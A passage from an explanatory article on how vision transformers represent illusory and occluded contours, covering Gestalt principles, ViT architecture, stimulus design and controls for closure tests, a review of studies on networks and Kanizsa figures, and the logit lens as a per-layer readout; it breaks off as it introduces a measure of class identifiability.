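# Finding where and how visual completion emerges in vision transformers

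## Visual completion and how a vision transformer processes an image

Visual completion is the representation of a contour, surface or shape that an image shows only in part. The best-known demonstration is the Kanizsa triangle, named after the Italian psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa. It consists of three black discs, each missing a wedge, and three V-shaped pairs of lines. Most people see a solid white triangle pointing upwards, a little brighter than the paper around it, which seems to lie on top of three complete discs and a second, black-outlined triangle pointing down. Illusions Index's *Kanizsa Triangle* points out that the figure contains none of these shapes. The white is the same inside and outside the upright triangle, and much of each side has no edge. The usual explanation is that the visual system favours the likelier scene, since notched discs would rarely line up like this by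 chance but surfaces often cover one another.

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, represents them as vectors, and passes information between those vectors. In some tests, these networks behave as if they too fill in what the image leaves out. Researchers want to know how deep in the network this happens and which components do it. To find out, they need some vocabulary from the psychology of perception and a fairly precise understanding of the network.

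### The Gestalt terms

The vocabulary comes from Gestalt psychology, a school that Max Wertheimer, Kurt Koffka and Wolfgang Köhler developed in Berlin in the early twentieth century. They held that people perceive organized wholes rather than assembling them from independent points of sensation. *A Century of Gestalt Psychology in Visual Perception* (Wagemans, Elder et al., 2012) reviews research on this idea.

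An **illusory contour** is an edge that a viewer sees where the image has no change in brightness or colour, like the sides of Kanizsa's white triangle. The notched discs that produce the illusion are called inducers. Psychologists also call this effect modal completion, because the viewer has a sensory impression of an edge. In **amodal completion**, the viewer has no such impression. When a black bar runs behind a grey square and comes out on the other side, the viewer takes it for one bar and could sketch the hidden part, but sees no black edge across the grey. Kanizsa's figure contains both kinds of completion, since the discs and the downward-pointing triangle continue amodally behind the white one.

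**Proximity** is the tendency to group things that lie close together. If every second dot in an evenly spaced row moves towards its left-hand neighbour, the row looks like a series of pairs. **Good continuation** is the tendency to group elements that form a smooth path. Two crossing curves look like two smooth lines, although they could equally be two bent lines touching at their corners. Wagemans and colleagues describe a cleaner test by Field, Hayes and Hess from 1993, who hid a path of short line segments in a field of similar segments. Observers found the path easily when its segments pointed along it, but could not see it when their orientations were random, even though the spacing was the same.

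**Closure** is the tendency to group elements that form a closed figure. For example, if one line joins the two left-hand ends of an X and another joins the two right-hand ends, people tend to see two triangles touching at their tips instead of two crossing strokes. The evidence that closure is a separate grouping cue is weaker than its fame suggests. An early experiment found that people detect closed contours better than open ones, but Tversky, Geisler and Perry found only a small advantage when they controlled more closely for good continuation. A network that responds strongly to a closed outline could likewise be responding to its smoothness.

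**Figure-ground organization** means deciding which side of a boundary is the object and which is the background. In Rubin's vase, the standard example, viewers see either a black vase in the centre, with the white seeming to continue behind it without a shape of its own, or two white faces in profile at the sides. **Convexity** is one of the cues that influence the decision. If wavy borders divide a panel into black regions that bulge outwards and white regions that curve inwards, people tend to see black shapes on a white background. Convexity also affects grouping, since people link separated pieces of contour more readily when the completed shape would be convex. These principles describe tendencies, and Peterson (2026) writes in *Gestalt Perception* that a large majority of observers, but not all, report what they predict.

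To complete a contour across a gap, the visual system must determine whether two visible pieces belong to the same contour and what shape the missing piece has. In 1991, Kellman and Shipley proposed a geometric rule for whether pieces belong together, which they called relatability. Under this rule, two edges connect if their straight extensions meet and the turn from one to the other is no more than 90 degrees. The shape is much less constrained, because infinitely many curves could fit behind an occluder, although people see only a few of them. A network might determine that two pieces belong together without determining the shape between them, so belonging and shape require separate measurements.

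### What studies mean by completion

Papers on neural networks use "completion" for at least three different results. The first is a response to an illusory edge, in which the network receives every pixel and its activations at a blank gap resemble those for a real edge. The second is amodal completion, in which the network has to represent the hidden part of an object at a location where the image shows the occluding object. The third is masked completion, in which the experimenter withholds some patches and the network predicts their content.

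Masked completion has no close counterpart in ordinary vision. The network receives an explicit signal that part of the image is missing, and it has often been trained only to fill such gaps. It can do well by continuing a texture or a flat colour, without representing any contour. With an illusory contour, by contrast, no pixels are missing and the region where the contour appears is blank, so a network that only describes its input faithfully will show no edge there.

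Evidence for one of these kinds of completion is therefore not yet evidence for another. A reported Kanizsa effect in a vision transformer is evidence about illusory contours. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (Arnold and Gröbner, 2026) reports convex completions in the model BEiT, which are evidence about masked completion. Even in people, the relation between modal and amodal completion is unsettled after decades of experiments. The completed contour belongs to the surface in front in modal completion and to the surface behind in amodal completion. Wagemans and colleagues report that effects of this kind count against a single mechanism, but that one flexible mechanism that takes depth and lighting into account could also explain them. A shared mechanism in a network therefore needs to be demonstrated separately.

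### One image through a ViT-B/16

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the reference design for vision transformers. It applied the transformer, until then mainly a language model, to images with as few changes as possible. Its "Base" model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, called ViT-B/16, has 12 layers, 12 attention heads in each layer and about 86 million parameters.

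Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. For an image of height $H$ and width $W$ and patches of side $P$, the number of patches is

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2} = \frac{224 \times 224}{16^2} = 196,$$

a grid of 14 by 14. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values. The model flattens them into a list and multiplies the list by a learned matrix $\mathbf{E}$, which gives a vector of length $D$ = 768 (that the two numbers agree is an accident of the sizes). This vector is the patch token, and the model will update it at every layer. In front of the 196 patch tokens the model places one extra learned vector, the class token, from which it will later read its prediction. It then adds to each of the 197 tokens a learned position embedding, a vector that marks the token's place in the sequence:

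$$\mathbf{z}_0 = [\mathbf{x}_{\text{class}};\ \mathbf{x}_p^1\mathbf{E};\ \dots;\ \mathbf{x}_p^{N}\mathbf{E}] + \mathbf{E}_{pos}$$

Before training, the position embeddings contain no information about the two-dimensional layout. The model has to learn from data that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1, and which patches lie on the same line.

Each layer then makes two updates, and adds each one to what was there before:

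$$\mathbf{z}'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1})) + \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}$$

$$\mathbf{z}_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(\mathbf{z}'_\ell)) + \mathbf{z}'_\ell$$

LN is layer normalization, which rescales each token to a standard range. MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. MSA, multi-head self-attention, is the only step that moves information between tokens. Each head computes from every token a query $\mathbf{q}$, a key $\mathbf{k}$ and a value $\mathbf{v}$, all of length 64 in this model. The weight with which token $i$ draws on token $j$ is

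$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right),$$

where the softmax makes the weights of each token $i$ positive and lets them sum to one. The head averages the values with these weights, and an output matrix turns the average into a vector of length 768. For one head and one image the weights fill a table of 197 by 197 entries.

Because every update is an addition, the state of a token at the end is a sum. If $\mathbf{o}_{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ at a given token, and $\mathbf{m}_\ell$ the output of that layer's MLP, then, leaving out constant bias terms,

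$$\mathbf{z}_{12} = \mathbf{z}_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{12}\mathbf{o}_{\ell,h} + \mathbf{m}_\ell\right).$$

This running sum is the residual stream. Arnold and Gröbner describe it as a communication channel in which each component reads the current sum, computes something from it and adds the result back. For ViT-B/16, the final vector at any token is the initial embedding plus 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs, so a researcher can examine what each one contributed. But a head's output depends on everything that earlier components added, so its term shows only its direct contribution, not its effect on what later components add. The equations number the layers from 1, but studies of individual heads usually count from zero, so L0H9 means head 9 of the first layer.

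The model normalizes the final class token, and a classification layer converts it into one score per category. This layer doesn't use the final patch tokens, so information at a patch can affect the scores only if some attention head has moved it to the class token, directly or through other patches. The patch tokens could therefore represent a completed contour that has no effect on the predictions, and an experiment that measured only the predictions would miss it.

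### Why a contour needs exchange between tokens

A drawn circle 160 pixels wide passes through about forty patches. Each patch contains only a short arc, which could belong about equally well to a circle, a wavy line or the corner of a rounded box, so no single patch shows that the arcs form one circle.

An illusory contour can cross patches that are blank. For example, a simple Kanizsa triangle, with discs and no lines, might have a base 128 pixels long that runs through the middle of a row of patches. If the edges of the cut-out wedges supply 32 pixels at each end, the remaining gap is 64 pixels, or four plain white patches. The model multiplies identical pixels by the same matrix, so the tokens for these four patches start out identical to the token of any other white patch except for their position embeddings. Layer normalization and the MLP process each token separately, so they can't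 bring in information from other patches. Anything a gap token comes to represent about an edge must therefore come through attention from the patches that show the discs.

The early layers of a convolutional network, the older standard design for vision, combine only neighbouring pixels. The network can therefore relate the two ends of the base only after enough layers that each unit covers an area containing both. In a vision transformer, attention is global from the start, so a head in the first layer can draw on both discs at once. That layer's MLP could then detect that the two notches line up. The architecture therefore allows completion from the first layer on, but researchers have to measure whether training produces it and how early.

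### Training objectives

The models in later experiments share roughly the design above and differ mainly in their training. What a model learned to do affects what it might complete.

In **supervised classification**, the model learns to predict each image's category label. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on datasets ranging from 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes to 303 million images in 18,000 classes. **CLIP** trains an image encoder and a text encoder together to produce similar vectors for an image and its own caption, and dissimilar vectors for mismatched pairs.

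**Masked autoencoding (MAE)** hides most of the patches, typically three quarters, and trains the model to predict their pixel values. The encoder processes only the visible patches, and a smaller decoder, which researchers usually discard after training, predicts the hidden ones. **BEiT** also learns from hidden patches, but it predicts a code for each one instead of its pixel values. These codes, called visual tokens, come from a finite set, and a separate network assigns them to the patches beforehand. Arnold and Gröbner chose BEiT because predicting codes is a classification problem, so researchers can measure how strongly each component favours one code over another.

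**DINO** is trained by self-distillation, without labels or captions. A student network receives one crop of an image and learns to match a teacher network's output for a different crop. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's past weights.

Of these objectives, only MAE and BEiT directly reward predicting missing content. Their success at masked completion is therefore expected, and it is more interesting to see which completion they produce when several would fit. If a classifier, CLIP or DINO represents an illusory edge, it does so as a by-product of learning something else. DINO comes closer to rewarding completion than the other two, because matching a small crop to a large one favours features that predict the whole from a part.

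### Feedback in the brain and depth in the network

Many accounts of illusory contours in the brain depend on feedback. The primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, sends signals to higher areas that take in more of the scene, and those areas send signals back. V1 neurons then respond as if an edge were present, even though their own part of the visual field is blank. Delayed responses are one sign of this feedback. In the mouse experiments of *Brightness illusions drive a neuronal response in the primary visual cortex*, V1 neurons responded later to illusory gratings than to real ones, and inhibiting higher visual areas weakened the response only to the illusory gratings. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* gives a similar account for hidden parts of objects, in which the first forward sweep produces a partial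 representation and feedback then drives the neurons that represent the occluded features.

In *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2025), Shin, Ogando and colleagues recorded and stimulated neurons in mouse V1. They showed mice two images in which four inducers formed an illusory bar, and two more that recombined the upper and lower halves of the first pair, keeping every inducer but removing the bar. About 4.3 percent of neurons in cortical layer 2/3 of V1 responded to one of the illusory bars and to neither recombined image. These "IC-encoders" appeared to receive more connections from higher areas than neurons that responded to single inducers did. The researchers then used patterned light to activate small groups of IC-encoders, 18 cells on average, while the mice saw no image. A decoder trained on responses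 to real images identified the matching illusory figure from the activity of V1 neurons that the light had not targeted. It was correct in about 40 percent of trials, compared with 25 percent by chance and about 48 percent when the mice viewed real images. Activating a similar number of inducer-responsive neurons had no such effect within V1.

Shin and colleagues conclude that looped connectivity in the visual hierarchy is essential for inferring illusory contours. Their stimulation experiment supports a narrower claim, that activating these cells in mouse V1 is enough to produce much of the rest of the pattern. It doesn't show whether a different kind of system could reach the same result without a loop. They also cite earlier studies in which purely feedforward convolutional networks failed on illusory contours but succeeded once they had recurrent connections. *Recurrent computations for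 visual pattern completion* (Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result for heavily occluded objects, which feedforward networks of the time recognized poorly until the team added recurrence. But convolutional networks combine information locally, and a transformer's attention does not have that limit, so we can't reliably predict what a vision transformer will do from their failures.

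A vision transformer processes an image in a single forward pass, so later layers cannot send information back to earlier ones. However, the vector for a blank patch in the gap stays tied to that patch through all 12 layers, and each layer can update it with what the rest of the image implies about the patch. Engineers can unroll a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps into a feedforward network with one layer per step. A vision transformer resembles such an unrolled network, except that every layer has its own weights. Its successive layers can do some of the processing that the cortex does over time, so the lack of feedback does not rule out completion. It also means that the process happens in a fixed order, which a researcher can follow by examining one layer after another.

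The depth at which completion emerges also helps narrow down how it could work. Completion emerges at the first layer where a stated measure of it exceeds its controls. If that happens early, before the model's activations reveal what object the image shows, the mechanism is more likely geometric, such as linking edges that line up. If it happens late, knowledge of familiar shapes may be supplying the missing part. Psychologists have debated a similar question about people. The Gestalt school held that organization comes before memory, but Peterson reports accumulating evidence that memories of known objects are among the cues that organize a scene from the start. The comparison with people is limited because a network layer does not correspond to a cortical area. After the first layer, a patch token can already hold information from the far corner of the image, whereas the feedforward input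 to a V1 neuron covers only a small part of the visual field.

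## Designing images that test for completion

Most controls in a test for completion are images, so the first step is to draw images that differ in whether they prompt completion and in as little else as possible. No design fully achieves this, so each one rules out some simpler explanations of a positive result but leaves others open.

### Aligned and rotated inducers

The basic set has three images. In the aligned image, the notches of the inducers face one another, and people see an illusory triangle or square. In the disordered image, each inducer is rotated about its own centre, and the illusion disappears. The complete image shows the shape with a real outline.

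Rotation keeps the number of inducers, their positions and the amount of ink constant, so a network can't separate the first two images by brightness or by the presence of notches. But the notches in the aligned image all point to the centre, which makes it more symmetrical, and their edges lie on common lines. A network could respond to either property without representing anything in the gaps. For a Kanizsa square, a useful extra control is to turn every disc by 180 degrees, so that all the notches point outwards. The figure stays symmetrical and the edges stay on the same lines, but black ink now separates each edge from the gap, and the illusory square disappears. This control moves ink towards the middle of the image, so it complements other rotations but doesn't replace them.

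The complete image, which contains a drawn triangle, is the positive reference. If a measure doesn't register the drawn triangle, its failure to register an illusory one isn't evidence against completion. But if the researcher draws the outline over the aligned inducers, the complete and aligned images share those inducers and will resemble each other even if the model doesn't complete the triangle.

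In *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019) avoided this by using a plain triangle as the reference. Their aligned images showed only the triangle's three corners. They left out the discs of Kanizsa's figure because that figure mixes modal and amodal completion. Each side was 116 pixels long, with 3 to 29 pixels visible at each end, so 50 to 95 percent of the side was missing. For the disordered images, they turned the corners by 72, 144, 216 or 288 degrees. They also varied the triangle's orientation, its position and the background colour, which gave 32 complete, 192 aligned and 768 disordered images.

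### The closure index

To turn such a set into a number, Kim and colleagues compared the network's internal activations. For an aligned image $\mathbf{a}$, a disordered image $\mathbf{d}$ and a complete image $\mathbf{c}$, the closure index is

$$C = s\big(f(\mathbf{a}), f(\mathbf{c})\big) - s\big(f(\mathbf{d}), f(\mathbf{c})\big),$$

where $f$ gives the activations at a chosen layer as a vector and $s$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Take some invented numbers. If the aligned figure has a similarity of 0.82 to the complete triangle and the disordered figure 0.74, the index is 0.82 − 0.74 = 0.08. The network represents the aligned corners as a little more triangle-like.

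A layer can produce the same value without any completion, just by copying its input. Suppose all three images are in the same place, with lines one pixel wide on a black background. At the longest edge length, the aligned corners coincide with half of the triangle's outline, while the disordered corners share almost nothing with it except the three vertices. The cosine similarity to the complete image's raw pixels is then $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71, for the aligned image and close to zero for the disordered one, so the pixels alone give an index of about 0.7. Suppose also that a layer's activations consist of general features, which contribute 0.74 to both similarities, and a faint copy of the pixels, which adds 0.08 for the aligned image and nothing for the disordered one. The index is again 0.08.

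Kim and colleagues removed this overlap by always comparing fragments with a complete triangle of a different orientation and position. They kept the background colour the same because networks tend to respond more strongly to brighter images. They also checked the index on small networks whose behaviour they knew in advance. The index rose steadily with edge length in networks they had trained to separate complete and aligned figures from disordered ones, and stayed at zero in networks they had trained only to report the background colour. They therefore treated this steady rise as the sign of closure, which is stronger evidence than a single positive value.

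Their solution of moving the complete triangle creates a problem for vision transformers. Each patch token is tied to a position, so a transformer's response to a contour it completed in the right place might not resemble its response to a triangle drawn somewhere else. Restricting the index to the tokens in the gap avoids this problem and lets the complete triangle stay in the same position. The discs cover the same area whichever way they turn, so the gap patches are blank in both the aligned and the disordered image, and neither image has more pixel overlap with the reference there. Any difference between the two images at those tokens must have arrived through attention, although it could still be information about the inducers rather than an edge.

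### The dispute over convolutional networks

The closure index came out of a disagreement about convolutional networks. In 2018, Baker and colleagues replaced the output layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with a single unit. They trained that unit to tell fat rectangles from thin ones using only complete shapes, and it also classified illusory rectangles correctly. To find which pixels influenced the decision, they added random noise to the images and averaged over many trials. When people do the task, this method reveals the illusory edges, but it did not with AlexNet, so they concluded that deep convolutional networks do not perceive illusory contours.

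Kim and colleagues objected that the noise method shows which parts of the image matter but not what the network represents internally. They applied their index to Inception, a convolutional classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs, and found closure that increased with edge length. The same architecture showed no closure after training on white noise or on photographs with shuffled pixels. With random, untrained weights, it showed a weak effect, so part of a positive index can come from the architecture alone. In much smaller networks matched for classification performance, a convolutional design showed closure but a fully connected one did not.

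Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, used a different measure, which they adapted from experiments on people. They started with two images that differ in one element, such as the location of a dot, and added the same context to both. The context is uninformative by itself, but it can create a new feature, such as a line, that makes the two images easier to tell apart. If $D$ is the Euclidean distance between the activations for two images, the configural effect is

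$$CE = \frac{D_{\text{with context}} - D_{\text{without}}}{D_{\text{with context}} + D_{\text{without}}}.$$

With invented distances of 15 and 10, it is 5/25 = 0.2.

Biscione and Bowers tested 16 networks, four of them attention-based. At the output layer, all the supervised convolutional networks showed positive effects for dots that were close together or in a line, as people do. The vision transformers showed them consistently only for dots that were close together. In earlier layers the effects were absent or negative. With more complex figures, the supervised networks reliably reproduced only three of the five strongest human effects. The effects shrank and sometimes changed sign when Biscione and Bowers measured distance with the cosine, which ignores the length of the vectors.

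In *Finding Closure*, Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024) applied both measures to nine convolutional networks. They used a larger canvas because some disordered corners would have run off the edge of the original. They also added Kanizsa figures with notched discs.

| Network | Triangle corners (closure index) | Kanizsa triangle (closure index) | Square corners (configural effect) | Kanizsa square (configural effect) |
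|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | yes | small | yes | yes |
| DenseNet-121 | small | small | yes | yes |
| AlexNet | small | none | yes | yes |
| ResNet-50 | none | none | yes | yes |
| MobileNet V3 | none | small | yes | yes |
| Inception V3 | yes | none | yes | none |
| EfficientNet B0 | yes | small | yes | none |
| ShuffleNet V2 | yes | small | yes | none |
| SqueezeNet V1.1 | yes | small | none | none |

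The positive entries hold only when enough of the outline is visible. Inception V3, AlexNet and ResNet-50 showed no effect for Kanizsa triangles when measured by the closure index. Two of them did show an effect for Kanizsa squares when measured by the configural effect, and SqueezeNet showed the opposite pattern.

The measures give different results partly because they quantify different properties. A positive closure index means that the aligned figure resembles a real triangle even when orientation and position change. A positive configural effect means only that the network separates an illusory square from a broken one more strongly than it separates two of their parts, which symmetry could explain. Zhang and colleagues also tested triangles with one measure and squares with the other, so the difference in shape may explain some of the disagreement. They could not remove all the overlap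 between the large discs and the complete triangle. Neither measure locates an edge in the gap, as Baker and colleagues had tried to do, so a network could score positive on both and still fail the noise test.

### Abutting gratings

An abutting grating produces an illusory edge without discs. It consists of two sets of parallel lines that meet along a boundary, with one set shifted by half the line spacing. People see an edge along the boundary, although no line follows it and the average brightness is the same on both sides.

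In *Abutting Grating Illusion*, Fan and Zeng (2022) made such images from silhouettes. They split each silhouette into figure and background, filled both with the same grating, and shifted the grating in one of them by half a cycle. This removes the continuous brightness edge, so a standard edge detector doesn't recover the outline. They converted 160 silhouettes from 16 object categories, using four line directions and six spacings between 4 and 14 pixels, and tested 109 pretrained networks on them. Most, including the vision transformers, scored at or near the 6.25 percent expected by chance. Only five exceeded 20 percent in any condition, and three of those had been trained with DeepAugment, which heavily distorts the training images. A ConvNeXt network that recognized about 71 percent of the intact silhouettes did much worse on the gratings, so unfamiliarity with silhouettes can't explain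 its failure.

The remaining shortcut is the row of line ends along the illusory boundary. A filter that responds to line ends will respond all along that boundary, and Fan and Zeng found such filters in the first layer of a network trained with DeepAugment. Lowering the resolution then joins the separate responses. In all five networks they visualized, including one with random weights, the averaged activations ran along the illusory edge after an early step that shrinks the activation map. Activity along the boundary is therefore weak evidence of completion unless it exceeds that of an untrained network.

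Line spacing also matters, because at 2 pixels the lines touch at their corners and the image is no longer a standard abutting grating. At wide spacings, people also have trouble recognizing the object. Fan and Zeng tested 24 people, three per condition, and most were colleagues. This sample is enough to show that some settings are hard, but it gives only a rough human baseline.

Later work on gratings has focused on building networks that succeed. In *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) still say that existing networks usually fail, but they report much better results from one with feedback connections. They also gave it filters at several scales and an edge-detection task, so feedback is not the only possible reason for the improvement.

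### Fragmented outlines

A fragmented outline shows a familiar object as separate marks along its contours. The largest study of this kind is *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* by Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025). They extracted the contours from photographs of 48 everyday objects, four from each of 12 categories, and replaced them with marks at nine densities, from 12 to 100 percent of the number that fits without overlap. One version used short line segments that follow the contour, and the other used "phosphenes", which are round dots without a direction.

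Fifty people took part; 25 saw images made of segments and 25 saw images made of dots. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant chose one of the 12 categories. Because the sparsest images came first, practice might have improved people's performance on the denser ones. Ten other participants saw only the densest fragmented images, along with the full contours and photographs, and performed no differently.

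The researchers tested 1,038 networks, 257 of them vision transformers. They tested 621 of the networks without further training, which they call zero-shot, by translating the existing ImageNet labels into the 12 categories. For each of the 1,038 networks, they also trained a linear classifier on the activations of the second-to-last layer, using 120 new images for each condition.

People reached 50 percent accuracy with only 35 percent of the marks, when chance was 8.3 percent. The curves that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to the results put people at about 21 percent for the sparsest images and 83 percent for the densest. With trained classifiers, the pretrained networks start slightly higher, at 25 percent, but reach only 44. Zero-shot, they go from about 7 to 15 percent. Averaged over all conditions, including intact contours and photographs, the results were as follows:

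| Group | Mean accuracy | Best individual |
|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | 73% |
| Vision transformers, zero-shot | 16% | 36% |
| Vision transformers, trained classifier | 34% | 54% |

GPT-4o, the one multimodal chatbot in the comparison, came close to human performance without any training on the task.

People recognized objects more accurately from segments than from dots, and so did the networks on average. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference in accuracy "integration bias". Networks with a larger bias were better at recognizing fragmented objects overall. Accuracy and bias increased with the number of training images (correlations of 0.81 and 0.59), and only networks trained on around five billion images approached human accuracy. Architecture mattered much less. Among networks trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, vision transformers averaged 31.2 percent and convolutional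 networks 32.5 percent, not a significant difference.

They conclude that networks can learn contour integration from data at scale. The trend with training-set size is convincing, because they trained 514 of the networks themselves, many on subsets as small as about 500 images. It is less clear whether the networks complete contours. Dots control for the positions of the marks, but each segment also shows the local direction of the outline, which a network could use without linking the segment to its neighbours. Segments in the same places with random directions would be a stricter control, like the scrambled paths of Field, Hayes and Hess. The networks also output a category label, and a few distinctive pieces may be enough to identify a pair of glasses.

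### Changing only what lies far from the gap

In all these designs, the aligned and disordered images differ right next to the gap. *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept the area around the gap fixed and changed only distant parts of the image. The study used masked autoencoders, so its results concern masked completion.

One test hid a dot in a mirror-symmetrical pattern and moved its visible partner up or down by as much as 12 pixels. The dot that the model drew moved with the partner, and became fainter when the rest of the pattern was disrupted. Another test hid one segment of a dashed contour and rotated five distant segments, but left the hidden segment's two neighbours unchanged. The reconstruction changed, often becoming weaker or more diffuse. Copying the adjacent pixels can't explain either result, but both come from illustrated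 examples, not measurements over a large set.

They measured a third test more thoroughly. Part of a cross was missing, so the model could either continue the nearby straight edge or restore the fourth arm. Over 72 variants, the original model's output was much closer to the full cross (a mean squared error of 0.05, against 0.22 for the straight edge). They then trained the model further on "texforms", images that keep some texture and coarse form but scramble the layout of objects. After this training, its output was much closer to the straight edge (0.007, against 0.25 for the cross). The output of a copy trained further on the matching natural photographs was still closer to the cross. Training on images of whole objects therefore helps to sustain this kind of completion, at least in the single training run for each condition.

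Li and colleagues also drew Kanizsa squares with sides that bulge inwards or outwards, and masked the gaps. Curved sides make it harder for a model to pass the test by simply extending the visible edges. In their example with straight sides, both retrained models recovered the whole contour. With a strong outward bulge, the model with natural training still recovered all of it, but the texform model recovered only 31 percent. Across 20 figures, the natural model scored 0.52 and the texform model 0.26 on boundary F1, which combines the share of the true contour that a model draws with the share of its drawing that is correct.

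They then switched off the decoder's 128 attention heads one at a time. None of the 16 heads that mattered most for continuing a dashed contour were among the 16 that mattered most for accurate Kanizsa boundaries. The two tasks used different images and scores, so this doesn't prove that separate mechanisms exist, but it is a reason not to assume that results from one family of stimuli apply to another.

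### Problems that come from the patch grid

A careless design can turn the patch grid into a cue. For example, suppose a disc with a radius of 16 pixels is centred where four 16-pixel patches meet. If its quarter notch lines up with the grid, one of the four patches is completely white, but rotating the disc by 45 degrees leaves none completely white. An aligned Kanizsa square made of four such discs therefore has four more white patches than its rotated control, and a network could separate the two by that difference alone. The sides of the illusory square would also run exactly along patch borders, so no patch would contain an illusory edge for its token to represent.

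Shifting the whole figure by different amounts smaller than a patch and averaging the results prevents both problems. A shift of exactly 16 pixels doesn't help, because it only moves the same patch contents to new positions.

An illusory edge can also lie within a single patch. In an abutting grating with a spacing of 8 pixels, a 16-pixel patch on the boundary contains about two lines from each side. The model can detect the break from that patch's pixels alone, so detecting it is not evidence of completion over a distance. For a Kanizsa figure, the gap should contain whole blank patches. Along a row of 16-pixel patches, a gap of 31 pixels always contains at least one, and a gap of 64 pixels at least three.

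Reconstructions from masked models often have another artefact, visible seams where predicted patches meet the original image. Li and colleagues excluded a 6-pixel margin inside the mask to avoid counting these seams as contours.

Resizing can undo a careful layout. A common preprocessing routine enlarges an image to 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224. If the image is already 224 pixels wide, this stretches a 64-pixel gap to 73 pixels and moves every inducer relative to the grid. It also stretches a grating's spacing from 4 pixels to about 4.6. The software approximates the new spacing with uneven greys, which can leave a real difference in brightness along the illusory edge. Rotating an inducer as a bitmap carries a similar risk because it softens the edges of only the rotated version.

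Finally, most of these networks learned from photographs, so a network may fail on black shapes against white simply because the style is unfamiliar. Biscione and Bowers checked for this by adding a single dot to an otherwise empty background, and found that every network had responded to it by the middle layers. Lonnqvist and colleagues had a stronger check, because most of their networks recognized unbroken contour drawings well and failed only when the contours were in pieces.

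### A checklist for stimuli

These points also apply to the dart shapes, scrambled patches and randomly retextured images of later experiments.

- Draw aligned, disordered and complete versions in the same style. Give the first two equal amounts of ink, and leave the aligned inducers out of the complete one.
- Include a disordered version that preserves the symmetry, such as one with all the notches facing outwards.
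- Compute the closure index on the raw pixels before running the network. If it is clearly above zero, the images contain a shortcut.
- Use several gap lengths, and check that the effect grows as the gap shrinks.
- Run an untrained network of the same architecture on the same images.
- Leave at least one whole blank patch in every gap, and measure there as well as over the whole image.
- Shift the figure in steps smaller than a patch, and count the blank patches in each condition.
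- Draw at the final input size, redraw rotated shapes instead of rotating bitmaps, and inspect the exact array of pixels that enters the model.
- Confirm that the network can recognize or distinguish complete figures in the same style.
- If the claim is about global shape, keep everything near the gap fixed and change only distant parts.
- Choose the layer and the similarity measure before looking at the results, and report a second measure alongside.
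- Check that people see the illusion at the chosen sizes and spacings.

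## Reading predictions at each layer with the logit lens

A vision transformer normally computes its logits, the raw class scores that a softmax turns into probabilities, only after the last layer. The logit lens computes them after every layer by applying the model's final output layer to earlier activations. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method for language models in 2020. In a test for completion, it gives a curve of class scores across layers for the aligned figure and another for the rotated one. The layer where the curves separate is a first estimate of where the model begins to treat the figures differently.

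### The procedure for a classifier

Run the image through the model once and save the class token after every layer. Then apply the final layer normalization and the classification head to each saved token:

$$\mathbf{s}_\ell = \mathbf{W}\,\mathrm{LN}_f\!\left(\mathbf{z}_\ell^{\text{class}}\right) + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathrm{LN}_f$ is the normalization that normally follows the last layer, $\mathbf{W}$ has one row per class, and $\mathbf{b}$ holds one constant per class. For a ViT-B/16 with 1,000 classes, $\mathbf{W}$ is a 1,000 by 768 matrix. This analysis requires recording both the target's score and its rank among all the classes at every layer, because the score can rise while the rank falls if other classes gain more.

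Two checks catch most programming errors. At $\ell = 12$ the formula must reproduce the model's real output. At $\ell = 0$ the class token is still the same learned vector for every image, so the scores must be identical too.

The residual stream is a running sum, so the state after layer $\ell$ is the final state minus everything that later layers add. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that the logit lens amounts to setting those later additions to zero. The reading at layer 5 is therefore the prediction that would result if layers 6 to 12 added nothing, rather than a prediction the model itself makes.

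Classification heads differ between models. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe one with a hidden layer and a tanh nonlinearity, for which the whole head has to replace $\mathbf{W}$. They also tested models that average the patch tokens instead of using a class token, and these worked about equally well after they adjusted the learning rate. For those models, the logit lens should be applied to the average.

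*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit that gives access to more than 75 vision and video transformers, saves their activations and includes logit lens plots and ablations.

### Reading the patch tokens

Applying the same formula to the patch tokens gives a map of class scores over the image at every layer. This is appealing for studying completion because the gap in a figure lies at known patches. But most classification heads weren't trained to decode patch tokens. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) explains that the training signal comes only through the class token. Attention transforms a patch's vector on the way to the class token, so a patch may hold information about an object in a form that the head can't decode. A low score at a patch is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

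The readout nevertheless works better than this suggests. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, brought it from language models to vision. They tested seven vision transformers, mostly on ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with outlines of the objects, using five validation images per class. (Their printed formula leaves out the final normalization, even for the model's real output, so this may only be shorthand. Leaving it out in practice can change the ranking, because the normalization multiplies each dimension by its own learned factor.)

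Their measure is class identifiability:

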